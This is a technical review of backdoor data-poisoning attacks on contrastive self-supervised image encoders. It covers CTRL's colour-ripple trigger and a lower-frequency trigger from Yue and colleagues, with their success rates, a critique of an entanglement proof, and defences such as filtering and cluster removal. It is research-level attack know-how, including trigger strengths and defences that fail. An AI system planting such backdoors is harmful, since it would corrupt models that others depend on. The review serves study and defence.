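Because little else competes with the trigger at high frequencies, it is also conspicuous to anyone who looks at the frequencies instead of the picture. *A Dual Stealthy Backdoor* (2023) makes this criticism of FTrojan. But automatic searches can miss the trigger. When Wang and colleagues ran three general-purpose outlier detectors on the frequency data, only 5% to 6% of the images they ranked most unusual were poisoned. This was hardly better than picking at random, since 5% of all the images were poisoned.

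### How much the trigger changes a pixel

Li and colleagues use a trigger magnitude of 50 in the training images and 100 in the test images. On a block of 32 by 32 pixels, the DCT formula turns a magnitude of 50 into a change of at most

$$\frac{50}{16} \approx 3.1$$

levels for each pattern in Cb and in Cr, if pixel values run from 0 to 255. Where the peaks of the two patterns coincide, the change approaches 6.3 levels. The average size is smaller, with a root-mean-square change of 2.2 levels in each channel.

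The trigger's overall size confirms the scale. Li and colleagues give it as an $L_2$ norm of about 0.7, meaning the square root of the summed squared changes over all pixels and colours. The DCT preserves sums of squares, so two patterns of magnitude 50 contribute $2 \times 50^2$ in each chrominance channel. Converting equal changes in Cb and Cr to red, green and blue with the older, more common weights, and then dividing by 255 to put pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1, gives

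$$\frac{1}{255}\sqrt{2\times 50^2\,\left(1.402^2 + 1.058^2 + 1.772^2\right)} \approx 0.69$$

The match supports the scale of 0 to 255, the factor of 1/16 and the presence of both patterns in both channels. The FTrojan preprint gives a different constant in its DCT formula, which would double the change per pixel, but its measured signal-to-noise ratios fit 1/16, so the constant is probably a typing error.

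The ripple's colours follow from the three constants in the formula. Where Cb and Cr both rise by 3.1 levels, blue rises by 5.5, red rises by 4.4 and green falls by 3.3, while luminance stays the same. Half a wavelength away, these changes reverse, so the picture alternates between very faint magenta and green tints.

Li and colleagues describe the trigger as invisible even when magnified 20 times, but the accompanying picture's caption says they magnified it 20 times to make it evident. That magnification would turn a ripple of 3 levels into one of about 60, which would be hard to miss on a plain background.

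Each 64 by 64 image in ImageNet-100 contains four blocks, so it carries four copies of the pattern. The wavelength in pixels is the same as on CIFAR-10.

### Success at a 1% poisoning rate

The main experiment used a ResNet-18 encoder, trained with each of three methods on each of three datasets. The trigger was the weaker one in training and the stronger one at test time, and the results are averages of three runs.

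| Dataset | Measure | SimCLR | BYOL | SimSiam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Success rate | 85.3% | 61.9% | 74.9% |
| | Clean accuracy | 80.5% | 82.2% | 82.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Success rate | 68.8% | 42.3% | 83.9% |
| | Clean accuracy | 47.6% | 50.8% | 52.6% |
| ImageNet-100 | Success rate | 20.4% | 37.9% | 39.2% |
| | Clean accuracy | 42.2% | 45.9% | 40.2% |

The poisoned encoders' clean accuracy is within 1.4 points of the unpoisoned encoders' in every case, so an ordinary accuracy check would not reveal the backdoor. On CIFAR-100 with SimSiam, the classifier assigns triggered images to the target class more often than it assigns clean images to their correct classes.

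No training method is consistently the most vulnerable. The attack's success rate is highest against SimCLR on CIFAR-10 but lowest against SimCLR on ImageNet-100. On ImageNet-100, the success rates are far above the 1% expected by chance. But the attack failed on more than 60% of the images with every method, even though the poisoned images would fill almost the whole target class.

CTRL's margin over the patch attack depends on the dataset. On CIFAR-100, CTRL reached at least 42.3%, while the randomly placed patch never exceeded 6.3%. On CIFAR-10 with BYOL, the gap was much smaller, with CTRL at 61.9% and the patch at 46.2%.

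The first version of the paper made the gap look larger. In it, Li and colleagues described the patch as randomly placed and reported success rates of 10.5% to 11.2% on CIFAR-10. The published version gives the same numbers for a patch fixed in the lower-right corner and adds much higher results for the random patch. The published comparison is the one to use because it separates the two positions.

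A separate control used a random pattern that covered the whole image and had the same $L_2$ norm as the spectral trigger. It did no better than chance, with 10.3% to 10.7% on CIFAR-10 and 1.1% to 1.2% on CIFAR-100, so covering the whole image is not enough at this strength. The regular wave seems to matter, but the control does not isolate its effect, because a random pattern also spreads its strength over many frequencies and may put some of that strength into brightness.

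The backdoor can also affect a classifier whose classes differ from those in the poisoned dataset. Li and colleagues trained an encoder with SimCLR on poisoned CIFAR-100 images, then trained a classifier on it for CIFAR-10. The classifier was right on 55.7% of clean images and 20.5% of triggered ones. When the poisoned class was "truck" and the new task had no such class, the classifier tended to assign triggered images to related classes such as "bus" and "pickup truck".

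Detectors designed for supervised backdoors generally did worse against CTRL than against supervised attacks, but strong random noise in the training images reduced CTRL's success.

### Fewer poisoned images

The success rate falls steeply when the attacker poisons fewer images. Li and colleagues give these results for CIFAR-100 with SimCLR. The middle columns are calculated from the size of the dataset.

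| Poisoning rate | Poisoned images | Share of the target class | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50 | 10% | 12% |
| 0.3% | 150 | 30% | 34% |
| 0.5% | 250 | 50% | 59% |
| 0.7% | 350 | 70% | 64% |
| 1.0% | 500 | 100% | 69% |

Most of the gain comes before half the class carries the trigger. Poisoning the second half adds only 10 points.

On CIFAR-10 with SimCLR, raising the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 1% added 61.2 percentage points to the attack success rate. If the success rate at 1% was the 85.3% of the main experiment, it was about 24% at 0.1%, compared with about 10% by chance. Li and colleagues write "61.2% increase", which could also mean a relative change. But then the success rate at 0.1% would be about 53%, higher than the almost 50% they report at 0.5%, so only the percentage-point reading fits a success rate that rises with the poisoning rate.

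The paper describes a poisoning rate of 0.5% as 100 images, but 0.5% is 250 images. If the experiment used 100, the success rate of almost 50% corresponds to a poisoning rate of 0.2%, and the attack is more efficient than the curve suggests. The number is more likely 250, because the curve is plotted against the percentage.

Comparing the two datasets suggests that the number of poisoned images matters more than their share of the class. With 250 poisoned images, the success rate was almost 50% on CIFAR-10 and 59% on CIFAR-100. With a tenth of the class poisoned, it was 85% on CIFAR-10 (500 images) and 12% on CIFAR-100 (50 images). Two datasets with one training method are not enough to establish a rule, but an attacker who could supply only a few dozen images would have had little success on either dataset.

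Li and colleagues conclude that self-supervised and supervised learning are comparably vulnerable, but their results support this better when 1% of the training images are poisoned than at lower rates. At 1%, the same kind of trigger reached 100% attack success on a supervised network and 85.3% on SimCLR. The gap is much wider at 0.1%, where FTrojan already had a high success rate on CIFAR-10. Part of the difference may arise because FTrojan also changes the labels of poisoned images, which CTRL cannot do.

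### The stronger pattern behind the 99% figure

The attacker can use a weaker trigger pattern in the training images than at test time. A weak pattern helps the poisoned images escape notice in someone else's collection. Making it stronger at test time doesn't affect clean accuracy, because training has already finished.

The abstract reports a success rate of at least 99% on CIFAR-10 with at most 1% of the images poisoned. No result in the paper's main table reaches 99%. The figure comes from an experiment that kept the training magnitude at 50 and raised the test magnitude to 250. The table below lists Li and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results with SimCLR, along with the calculated change in each chrominance channel.

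| Test magnitude | Largest change per pattern | Reported success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.1 levels | 36% or 67.3% |
| 100 | 6.3 levels | 85.3% or 86.3% |
| 250 | 15.6 levels | 99% |

At magnitude 250, a single pattern changes blue by up to 28 levels. Wang and colleagues found no visible abnormality from patterns in the middle and high frequencies at magnitudes up to 100, well below 250. The 99% success rate is for test images, where the pattern is five times as strong as in the training images, so it doesn't describe the images that are claimed to be indistinguishable from clean ones. The stronger pattern matters little if nobody looks at the test image.

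The two results at magnitude 50 are hard to reconcile. The 36% comes from the experiment on test-time strength, and the 67.3% comes from a comparison of ways to train the classifier. That comparison does not specify whether "trigger magnitude" refers to the training images, the test images or both, but the default training magnitude is 50, so the setting at 50 should be the same under any reading. Retraining the encoder along with the classifier does not explain the difference either, because it gave 65.1%. But at magnitude 100, the two results for a fixed encoder agree to within a percentage point.

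The discrepancy affects the comparison with patches. The random patch reached 33.2% on CIFAR-10 with SimCLR and was not made stronger at test time. If the 36% figure is right, a colour ripple kept at the same strength in training and testing barely beats the patch. If the 67.3% figure is right, the ripple succeeds about twice as often as the patch.

When Li and colleagues raised the trigger's training and test magnitudes together, the success rate rose to 100% and then fell to zero. They explain this with a theorem about entanglement.

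### How the training set-up changes the result

When Li and colleagues removed augmentations one at a time on CIFAR-10, the success rate usually fell. It should have risen if augmentation only damaged the trigger.

| Augmentation removed | SimCLR | BYOL | SimSiam |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.3% | 61.9% | 74.9% |
| Crop and resize | 11.6% | 16.3% | 25.9% |
| Horizontal flip | 53.4% | 47.3% | 50.7% |
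| Colour jitter | 18.3% | 10.4% | 11.9% |
| Greyscale | 99.8% | 26.6% | 12.2% |

Without greyscale, no augmentation step in SimCLR erased the ripple, and the success rate rose to nearly 100%, as expected if success depends only on the ripple surviving augmentation. But the same change sharply reduced success on BYOL and SimSiam.

Li and colleagues suggest that strong augmentations help the attack because they affect how closely the encoder groups triggered images with the target class. Jitter and greyscale may help for a simpler reason. Without them, two views of a picture share its overall colours, so the encoder can match the views by colour and rely less on the ripple. This would not explain why removing flips lowered the success rate with all three methods, or why removing greyscale helped the attack on SimCLR.

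Removing an augmentation is a poor defence because it also lowers clean accuracy. Without cropping, the encoders' clean accuracy fell sharply, to 10.3% for SimSiam, which is about the same as guessing. Without colour jitter, it fell by five to eight points.

The success rate also varied considerably with the encoder and the method of selecting images to poison. With SimCLR on CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues measured 79.8% on MobileNet-V2, 54.8% on SqueezeNet and 38.3% on ShuffleNet-V2, three smaller networks. The ShuffleNet-V2 rate is less than half the ResNet-18 rate, although they describe the attack as insensitive to the choice of encoder. Different ways of choosing which target-class images to poison gave rates from 31.2% to 85.3%.

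The CTRL paper concludes that training length had a limited effect. Yet the success rate on BYOL was 61.9% in the main experiment, after 500 epochs (passes through the data), and above 80% in most of the runs of 600 to 1,000 epochs. The tables give averages without the spread between runs, so it is unclear how much of this difference is chance. Later papers measured quite different success rates for the same trigger.

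## Why the surviving pattern becomes tied to the target class

For the backdoor to work, the ripple must move the features of a dog image, for example, into the region of the target class, such as trucks. An encoder could detect the ripple without this happening. If the ripple had its own direction in feature space, a dog image containing it would have the features of a dog plus those of a ripple, and a classifier trained on clean images would probably still label it "dog". Measurements on CIFAR-10 show that the ripple does move features into the target region. Researchers have proposed two explanations, but the published proof of one fails for the rescaled features that contrastive training compares.

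### One view or both

The first account, from the early version of Saha and colleagues' patch paper, is that the link forms when cropping leaves the patch in one view and only the dog in the other.

If so, methods that don't match views should be immune, as Jigsaw and RotNet were at a 0.5% poisoning rate. They were also immune when Saha and colleagues poisoned every training picture of the target class. Averaged over five target classes, the classifier assigned only 29 of the 4,950 test pictures from other classes to the target with Jigsaw and 35 with RotNet, compared with 2,383 with MoCo v2 and 3,292 with BYOL. (The paper prints a BYOL average of 2,463, which covers only three of the five classes.)

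This control shows that matching views matters, but it can't show which pairs create the link. The later experiment could show this because it put the patch in only one view of each poisoned picture, and the attack almost disappeared. *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up to the CTRL paper, describes a different explanation for the patch attack, in which the encoder adopts the patch as a key feature of the target class because the patch appears only in that class and has a rigid shape.

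In the second account, which Li and colleagues gave for CTRL, the trigger has to be in both views. Each view then shows a truck with a ripple, and matching them teaches the encoder to treat the ripple as part of a truck's appearance. *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* (2026) repeats this account, but it also describes *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment* (2025) as an attack that uses random cropping to strengthen the link between the trigger and the target class, so the role of cropping is still unresolved.

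On either account, the trigger has to appear mostly with one class. When Saha and colleagues put the patch on 5% of the training pictures, chosen at random from all classes, accuracy on patched test pictures was 41.7%, compared with 46.6% for an unpoisoned encoder. When they patched a fifth as many pictures, all from one class, accuracy fell to 33.7%.

### The algebra behind the second account

Li and colleagues support their account with a simplified model. Let $x$ be a clean picture of the target class, $r$ the trigger and $x_*$ the picture with the trigger added. The model assumes that the encoder $f$ mixes the features of the two in fixed proportions:

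$$f(x_*) = (1-\alpha)\,f(x) + \alpha\,f(r)$$

The mixing weight $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1 and grows with the strength of the trigger. Feature vectors have length 1, so the inner product of two of them is their cosine similarity. A plus sign marks the second view. Let $s_{xx}$ be the similarity between $f(x)$ and $f(x^+)$, and $s_{rr}$ the similarity between $f(r)$ and $f(r^+)$. Let $s_{xr}$ be the average of the two similarities between the truck in one view and the trigger in the other. The similarity of the two views of a poisoned picture is then

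$$(1-\alpha)^2\, s_{xx} \;+\; \alpha^2\, s_{rr} \;+\; 2\alpha(1-\alpha)\, s_{xr}$$

The first term compares truck with truck, the second compares trigger with trigger, and the third compares truck with trigger. Training increases the whole sum, and Li and colleagues argue that it therefore increases the similarity between truck and trigger too.

To turn this into a bound, they assume that a well-trained encoder gives the two views a similarity of at least $1-\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is small. The first two similarities can't exceed 1, so the last term has to supply the rest:

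$$2\alpha(1-\alpha)\, s_{xr} \;\ge\; 1-\epsilon-(1-\alpha)^2-\alpha^2 \;=\; 2\alpha(1-\alpha)-\epsilon$$

They also assume that augmentation leaves the trigger's features unchanged, so $f(r^+)=f(r)$. Treating the two similarities averaged in $s_{xr}$ as equal then gives

$$f(x)^{\mathsf T} f(r) \ge 1-\frac{\epsilon}{2\alpha(1-\alpha)}$$

Now add the trigger to a dog, $\tilde x$. The features of unrelated pictures are roughly perpendicular in a space with many dimensions, so the dog itself contributes nothing on average to the similarity with a clean truck. The trigger contributes $\alpha$ times the bound above:

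$$\mathbb E\left[f(\tilde x_*)^{\mathsf T} f(x)\right] \ge \alpha - \frac{\epsilon}{2(1-\alpha)}$$

This similarity is what Li and colleagues call entanglement. (The word has another meaning in *Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning* (2024), where it refers to triggered images that resemble augmented ones.) For $\epsilon = 0.02$, the bound takes these values:

| Mixing weight $\alpha$ | Lower bound on similarity |
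|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 |
| 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 0.95 | 0.75 |
| 0.99 | −0.01 |

The peak is at $\alpha = 1-\sqrt{\epsilon/2}$, which is 0.9 here. Li and colleagues conclude that a trigger can be too weak to affect the features much, or so strong that it dominates them.

### Where the proof fails

The theorem doesn't show that entanglement falls for strong triggers, although Li and colleagues read it that way. It gives only a lower bound on the similarity, and that bound can fall while the similarity itself rises. At $\alpha = 0.99$ the bound is −0.01, which is compatible with a similarity near 1.

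The assumption that augmentation leaves the trigger's features unchanged is also too strong for CTRL. Crops change the ripple's wavelength, and greyscale conversion removes it from exactly one view in 32% of pairs. For such a pair, the model gives

$$f(x_*)^{\mathsf T} f(x^+) = (1-\alpha)\,f(x)^{\mathsf T} f(x^+) + \alpha\,f(r)^{\mathsf T} f(x^+)$$

The last term again links trigger and truck. According to the model, pairs with the trigger in only one view should therefore also build the backdoor, but the one-view patch experiment did not find this. The encoder can instead match such a pair by ignoring the trigger, which reduces $\alpha$. The model leaves out this possibility because it treats $\alpha$ as fixed.

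The most serious problem concerns the length of the vectors. The squared length of the mixture is

$$\left\|(1-\alpha)f(x)+\alpha f(r)\right\|^2 = 1-2\alpha(1-\alpha)\left[1-f(x)^{\mathsf T} f(r)\right]$$

This equals 1 only if $f(x)$ and $f(r)$ are the same vector. In the proof, the features of every picture, including poisoned ones, lie on a sphere of radius 1, so assuming a linear mixture already implies the conclusion that the trigger and truck features coincide.

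Rescaling the mixture to length 1, as cosine similarity does, would fix this problem but invalidate the bound. Suppose that the directions for truck, dog and trigger are mutually perpendicular, that augmentation changes none of them, and that $\alpha = 0.5$. The two views of a poisoned truck have identical features, so their cosine similarity is 1 and $\epsilon$ is 0. The theorem would require a triggered dog to have a similarity of at least 0.5 with a clean truck. The actual similarity is 0, and the triggered dog's similarity with a clean dog is 0.71, so a classifier would probably label it "dog".

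Without rescaling, the same features give the poisoned views an inner product of only 0.5. In the proof, that shortfall comes from a lack of overlap between trigger and truck, but here it comes entirely from the shorter vector. Matching two views of a poisoned truck therefore doesn't by itself force the trigger towards trucks. Some other property of training must do that, and the evidence that it happens is experimental.

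### Counting neighbours in feature space

To measure the overlap, Li and colleagues took 800 clean images from each class of CIFAR-10 and made ten augmented copies of each. They then added the trigger to 1,000 other images from all classes and found the 100 nearest neighbours of each triggered image among the augmented copies. The entanglement ratio is the average share of these neighbours that belong to the target class.

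They repeated this with stronger and stronger triggers, using the same magnitude in training and testing. The ratio rose from 0 to 100% and then fell gradually back to 0. The attack success rate followed a similar course but began to fall later. They attribute the delay to the classifier dividing feature space into regions, which lets triggered images drift some way from the target class before they cross a boundary.

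The start of the curve is puzzling, because a tenth of the 1,000 images should already belong to the target class, so a trigger too weak to have an effect should give a ratio of about 10%. The end of the curve is more informative, because a success rate of 0 means that even trucks carrying the trigger are no longer classified as trucks. A trigger this strong overrides the object in the image and moves the image's features elsewhere.

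The agreement between the two curves is limited evidence for a mechanism. Counting the classes of an image's neighbours is a common way to classify it, so the entanglement ratio is nearly a second measurement of attack success. The ratio does show where triggered images lie in feature space. The experiment also strengthened the trigger in training and testing together, so it can't show which change caused the fall. In CTRL's separate test with a fixed training magnitude, raising the test magnitude to 250 only helped the attack, which suggests that the stronger trigger in training caused the fall.

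A supervised backdoor can work even when triggered images lie apart from the target class in feature space. Li and colleagues put the CTRL trigger on 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, drawn from all classes, and trained a network with labels for 20 epochs. The attack succeeded every time, yet a two-dimensional map of the features showed triggered images and clean target-class images in separate clusters. Training on false labels can make the last layer of a network assign two distant clusters to the same class. In the contrastive setting, the classifier is trained only on clean images, so it never learns a label for a separate cluster of triggered images. For the attack to work, those images have to land near the target class.

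Li and colleagues also found that the supervised attack's success stayed near 100% as the trigger grew stronger. But *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues, 2026) proves that in certain regularised linear models, attack success peaks at a finite trigger strength in training and then declines. These models are far simpler than an image network, and the test trigger was kept fixed, whereas Li and colleagues strengthened the trigger in both training and testing. Still, a peak alone does not prove that the mechanism is specific to contrastive learning.

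### The objection from uniformity

Contrastive training also spreads the features of different images across the available space, a property called uniformity. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor Contrastive Learning via Bi-level Trigger Optimization*, argue that this weakens the link between the trigger and the target class. Poisoned images are different images but share one fixed ripple, so the more strongly the encoder represents the ripple, the more similar their features become and the harder the loss pushes them apart.

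SimCLR's loss pushes each view away from its negatives. In a batch of 512 CIFAR-10 images with 1% poisoned, each poisoned view has 1,022 negatives, of which about 10 carry the trigger and about 92 more show clean target-class images. The few triggered negatives can still have a large effect because the exponentials in the loss give most weight to the most similar negatives, especially when the constant $\tau$ is small. Sun and colleagues used 0.2 in this experiment, compared with 0.5 in the CTRL paper. BYOL and SimSiam have no negatives, so this argument applies to them less directly, although Sun and colleagues attribute a similar spreading effect to SimSiam's stop-gradient.

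To test the link, they trained SimCLR on CIFAR-10 for 800 epochs with "truck" as the target and 1% of the images poisoned. After each epoch they averaged the features of the triggered images to get a centre $C_{\text{trig}}$, did the same for each class $k$ to get $C_k$, and computed a normalised similarity:

$$S_N = \frac{\mathrm{sim}(C_{\text{trig}}, C_{\text{truck}})}{\frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=0}^{9}\mathrm{sim}(C_{\text{trig}}, C_k)}$$

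A value of 1 means triggered images are no closer to trucks than to the average class. Neither CTRL nor the patch attack reached a high value at any point in training, and both had low success rates. A trigger that Sun and colleagues optimised to stay close to the target class reached a much higher value and succeeded far more often.

These curves show that the link was weak in their runs, but not that uniformity weakened it. The ratio also becomes unstable if the average in its denominator is close to zero, and it doesn't measure how widely the triggered images scatter around their centre.

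Sun and colleagues then tracked two losses on the poisoned images alone. With their own trigger, the two views of each image matched better than with CTRL or the patch, and different poisoned images stayed closer together. They found the same pattern with BYOL and SimSiam. Since their trigger did better on both measures, the comparison doesn't show which one mattered. The closeness between different poisoned images may also be a result of the attack's success rather than its cause, because a working backdoor pulls triggered images together. Their trigger also adapts to each picture, so it differs from CTRL in more than its response to uniformity. A cleaner test would keep CTRL's trigger fixed and vary only how strongly the loss separates different images.

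### Trigger and object in the same features

The 2023 follow-up by Li and colleagues explains better than the theorem why the trigger must be neither too weak nor too strong. Poisoned truck images have to resemble clean ones because both show trucks, and resemble one another because they share the ripple. If the ripple is too faint, it doesn't link the poisoned images to one another, but if it obscures the truck, they no longer resemble the clean images.

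To test this, they estimated the mutual information between the features of a clean image and those of its triggered copy, which measures how much of the original content the trigger leaves intact. In the supervised attack, mutual information quickly dropped to its minimum while the success rate rose to about 100% and stayed there, meaning the network could ignore the object. In the contrastive attacks, mutual information declined gradually, and success peaked while some of the object's content remained.

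Patches gave a similar result. The table shows success rates for square patches on CIFAR-10 images, which are 32 pixels wide.

| Patch width in pixels | SimCLR | BYOL | MoCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.8% | 10.7% | 9.7% |
| 5 | 57.0% | 34.6% | 45.6% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 65.6% | 64.3% |
| 15 | 0.0% | 2.0% | 18.1% |
| 20 | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.8% |

A crop is more likely to keep at least part of a larger patch, so losing the trigger probably didn't cause the collapse. The exact figures are uncertain, since another table in the same paper gives 33.2% instead of 57.0% for the 5-pixel patch on SimCLR. The turning point also depends on the set-up. A 15-pixel patch covers 22% of the picture, but in the ImageNet-100 experiment, five pasted patches covering about a quarter of the picture did not weaken the attack.

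The link between the pattern and the target class forms mostly in the later layers of the network. Li and colleagues trained classifiers on features taken from different depths of a poisoned SimCLR encoder.

| Last block kept | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Stage 2, block 1 | 64.5% | 15.2% |
| Stage 3, block 2 | 72.1% | 54.2% |
| Stage 4, block 1 | 79.3% | 82.3% |
| Stage 4, block 2 | 83.1% | 86.4% |

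Features from the earliest layer tested already separate the classes fairly well, but the trigger's success rate there is only slightly above the 10% expected by chance. This is consistent with the encoder linking the ripple to a more abstract representation of trucks, rather than the ripple merely resembling trucks in colour or texture.

Li and colleagues also measured overlap in the reverse direction, by counting how many of the nearest neighbours of clean target-class images were poisoned. With MoCo on CIFAR-100, about 31% were, roughly the same share as came from the clean target class. In the supervised attacks, poisoned images were no more common among the neighbours than images of any other class. If the poisoned images in this count were target-class pictures, as they are in training, the result shows that the encoder still places truck images with the ripple near clean truck images.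 It doesn't show that a dog image with the trigger lands among trucks, which the original entanglement ratio does test.

The follow-up also compares how quickly the loss falls on poisoned and clean images during training. In supervised training, it falls much faster on the poisoned images, sometimes to zero within a few epochs, while in contrastive training it falls at similar rates on both. A defence that flags the 1% of images with the most suspicious loss caught 92.8% of the poisoned images in the supervised case but 2.4% with CTRL. However, flagging 10% of the images caught 56% of CTRL's poisoned ones, more than five times the share that random selection would catch, so the ripple does make those images somewhat easier to match.

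Poisoned and clean images can also be entangled without being thoroughly mixed. In a SimCLR encoder trained on CIFAR-10, the triggered images formed a tighter cluster than any clean class. They scored 0 on a scale that appears to run from 0 for the smallest average distance to 1 for the largest, while every clean class scored at least 0.56.

Defenders can search for that compactness. Li and colleagues removed the densest clusters from a training set with 1% poisoned images. One setting removed 96.6% of the poisoned images and 10.2% of the clean ones, and an encoder retrained on the rest had an attack success rate of 13.3%. A stricter setting removed only 0.4% of the clean images but missed about 100 poisoned ones, and the attack still succeeded 43.8% of the time.

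The tight cluster also limits the uniformity objection, because SimCLR left the triggered images closer together than those of any clean class, even though it pushes different images apart. The attack usually worked in these runs and usually failed in those of Sun and colleagues, so the balance between pulling triggered images together and pushing them apart probably depends on how the victim trains the encoder.

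## A lower-frequency trigger that also uses the brightness channel

CTRL's colour ripple disappears in greyscale, and blur weakens it. Yue and colleagues designed a trigger that should withstand both better, because its stripes are wider and appear in the brightness channel as well as the two colour channels. It succeeded on more than 91% of triggered CIFAR-10 images with two contrastive methods. The comparison with CTRL is uneven because this trigger changes the training images about five times as much, and the number of poisoned images is unknown but could be ten times as high.

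### Choosing frequencies from the images themselves

CTRL uses the same two frequencies for every target class. Yue and colleagues instead choose frequencies by examining images of the target class. They look for frequencies that common filters, such as Gaussian blur, leave almost unchanged. Among those, they prefer the ones whose natural strength varies most between images. For the CIFAR-10 class "automobile", they chose (1,10), (1,9) and (0,10).

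These frequencies are low only compared with CTRL's. On a 32-pixel image, index 10 means five full waves, each 6.4 pixels long, so the trigger consists of stripes about three pixels wide. Index 10 is roughly a third of the way up the frequency range, while the coarser of CTRL's two patterns is about halfway up.

CTRL adds the same amount to a coefficient in every image. Yue and colleagues instead replace the coefficient $F(u,v)$ with a fixed target value $T$, slightly above its average in the target class. The change at each pixel is then

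$$\left(T-F(u,v)\right)G(i,j,u,v)$$

where $G$ is the cosine pattern. The change therefore depends on the image. With a target of 65 for (1,10), an image whose coefficient is already 60 changes by at most 0.3 levels, while one with a coefficient of −60 changes by up to 7.8.

In 2022, Yue, Lv and colleagues limited the size of the change by trial and by looking at the results. In the 2023 conference version, *Invisible Backdoor Attacks Using Data Poisoning in Frequency Domain*, they replaced this judgement with an automatic search based on an image-similarity score.

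Every poisoned image contains the same three waves at the same strength, apart from rounding and clipped pixel values. The difference between a clean image and its poisoned copy varies from image to image, which is meant to defeat defences that try to reconstruct one fixed trigger. Yue and colleagues describe their trigger as having no specific pattern. That is true of this difference, but not of the poisoned images, and the encoder receives only those images.

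### Results on SimCLR and MoCo v2

Yue and colleagues trained ResNet-18 encoders on poisoned CIFAR-10 images, then trained classifiers on the encoders' features for CIFAR-10, STL-10 (larger photographs in ten classes) and GTSRB (43 classes of traffic signs). The table compares unpoisoned encoders with poisoned ones.

| Method | Classifier's dataset | Clean accuracy, unpoisoned | Clean accuracy, poisoned | Success rate, unpoisoned | Success rate, poisoned |
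|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | CIFAR-10 | 86.53% | 85.48% | 9.31% | 92.08% |
| SimCLR | GTSRB | 91.38% | 89.67% | 12.6% | 95.57% |
| SimCLR | STL-10 | 77.21% | 76.76% | 2.70% | 99.68% |
| MoCo v2 | CIFAR-10 | 84.03% | 82.24% | 9.29% | 91.55% |
| MoCo v2 | GTSRB | 89.64% | 87.90% | 8.38% | 94.60% |
| MoCo v2 | STL-10 | 72.65% | 71.83% | 3.11% | 99.78% |

The STL-10 results are the clearest evidence that the backdoor is in the encoder. The classifier assigned triggered images to STL-10's "car" class even though the poisoned images all came from CIFAR-10. For the CIFAR-10 results, neither version of the paper specifies whether the classifier's training images were clean. If they included the poisoned ones, the classifier could have learned part of the backdoor from the labels.

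On GTSRB, the attack was weaker than a targeted attack, because an attacker could expect most triggered signs to end up in a single class but could not choose which one. This traffic-sign dataset has no car class, and Yue and colleagues learned which class the trigger led to only after training. It was "speed limit 30" with SimCLR and "speed limit 100" with MoCo v2.

The brightness stripes give the trigger an advantage in these experiments because they survive greyscale conversion in every pair of views, whereas a colour-only trigger survives in both views of only 64% of pairs. Yue and colleagues did not test the brightness and colour parts separately, so how much this advantage contributed is unknown.

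The training probably included no blur. Yue and colleagues ran public code with its default augmentations, and leftthomas's documentation for that code, *SimCLR*, lists the absence of Gaussian blur as a difference from the original method. The MoCo code they cite also omits blur, although MoCo v2 added it. The contrastive experiments therefore don't test the resistance to filtering that guided the choice of frequencies.

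### How many images carried the trigger

Neither version states a poisoning rate. In the method description, the attacker transforms "the images in the target class" and inserts the pattern, which suggests that the whole class carried the trigger. On CIFAR-10 that would be 5,000 images, or 10% of the training set, compared with 500 for CTRL.

Other passages suggest a smaller number. Yue and colleagues write that the attacker poisons some of the samples, and the conference version adds a step that mixes the poisoned images with clean ones, though the clean ones could simply be the other nine classes. In a supervised experiment, they also tested a detector on images with the target label and reported that it wrongly flagged 100% of the clean ones. That figure makes sense only if some target-class images were clean. The papers support only an upper limit of 5,000 images.

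The loss of clean accuracy doesn't settle the question, because the papers don't report accuracy by class. On CIFAR-10, the average loss over all ten classes was 1.05 points with SimCLR and 1.79 with MoCo v2. Cars are a tenth of the test images, so if the whole loss fell on them, accuracy on clean cars would have dropped by about 10 and 18 points. An encoder that had seen cars only with stripes might show a loss of that kind.

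The uncertainty makes it hard to rank this attack against CTRL. Their success rates on SimCLR are 92% and 85%, respectively, which is a small gap if one attack used ten times as many poisoned images as the other. This attack's trigger is also much stronger than CTRL's, and its success rate with 500 poisoned images is unknown.

### What filtering does to fine and coarse patterns

Yue and colleagues compared their chosen frequencies with finer and coarser ones on CIFAR-10. They used a supervised ResNet-18 and filtered only the test images, just before classification. The last column appears to be for a Gaussian filter, because its figure for the chosen frequencies matches the result they report separately for that filter.

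| Frequencies | Target strengths | Success rate, unfiltered | Success rate, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| (28,0), (30,0), (31,0) | 25 to 40 | 97.15% | 4.32% |
| (1,10), (1,9), (0,10) | 65 to 80 | 91.00% (2022) or 95.56% (2023) | 86.12% |
| (1,7), (3,6), (5,3) | 85 to 130 | 88.18% | 84.68% |

The finest patterns were the most successful until the filter removed them. The blur formula predicts this loss, since a full Gaussian kernel with a width of $\sigma = 1$ leaves about 1% of (31,0) and 62% of (0,10). Going coarser than the chosen frequencies brought no further gain, and the coarsest trigger needed to be stronger and still succeeded slightly less often.

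Filtering lowers the chosen trigger's success rate by an uncertain amount, about 5 points with the 2022 figure and 9 with the 2023 figure. The 2022 version already gave 95.56% in its main results, so the later version may simply correct an inconsistency. But the correction weakens the claim that stronger triggers are more effective. When Yue and colleagues varied the strength of the chosen pattern, the 2022 success rates rose from 87.84% to 91.00% to 91.62%. With the middle value corrected to 95.56%, the strongest trigger does worse than the medium one.

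The strongest trigger also did worse than the medium one after filtering, at 78.80% compared with 86.12%. A linear filter weakens both by the same proportion, so the difference may come from variation between training runs. Differences of a few points in these tables therefore mean little, but the fall from 97% to 4% is meaningful.

Filtering the test images was a costly defence in this experiment.

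| Filter | Clean accuracy | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.63% | 91.00% or 95.56% |
| Gaussian | 57.26% | 86.12% |
| Mean | 51.84% | 79.23% |
| Median | 76.50% | 88.66% |
| SVD, which removes unusual frequencies | 74.33% | 93.52% |

Part of the lost accuracy probably comes from the mismatch between sharp training images and filtered test images. Blurring images during contrastive training is a different intervention, because it changes what the encoder learns and reduces this mismatch.

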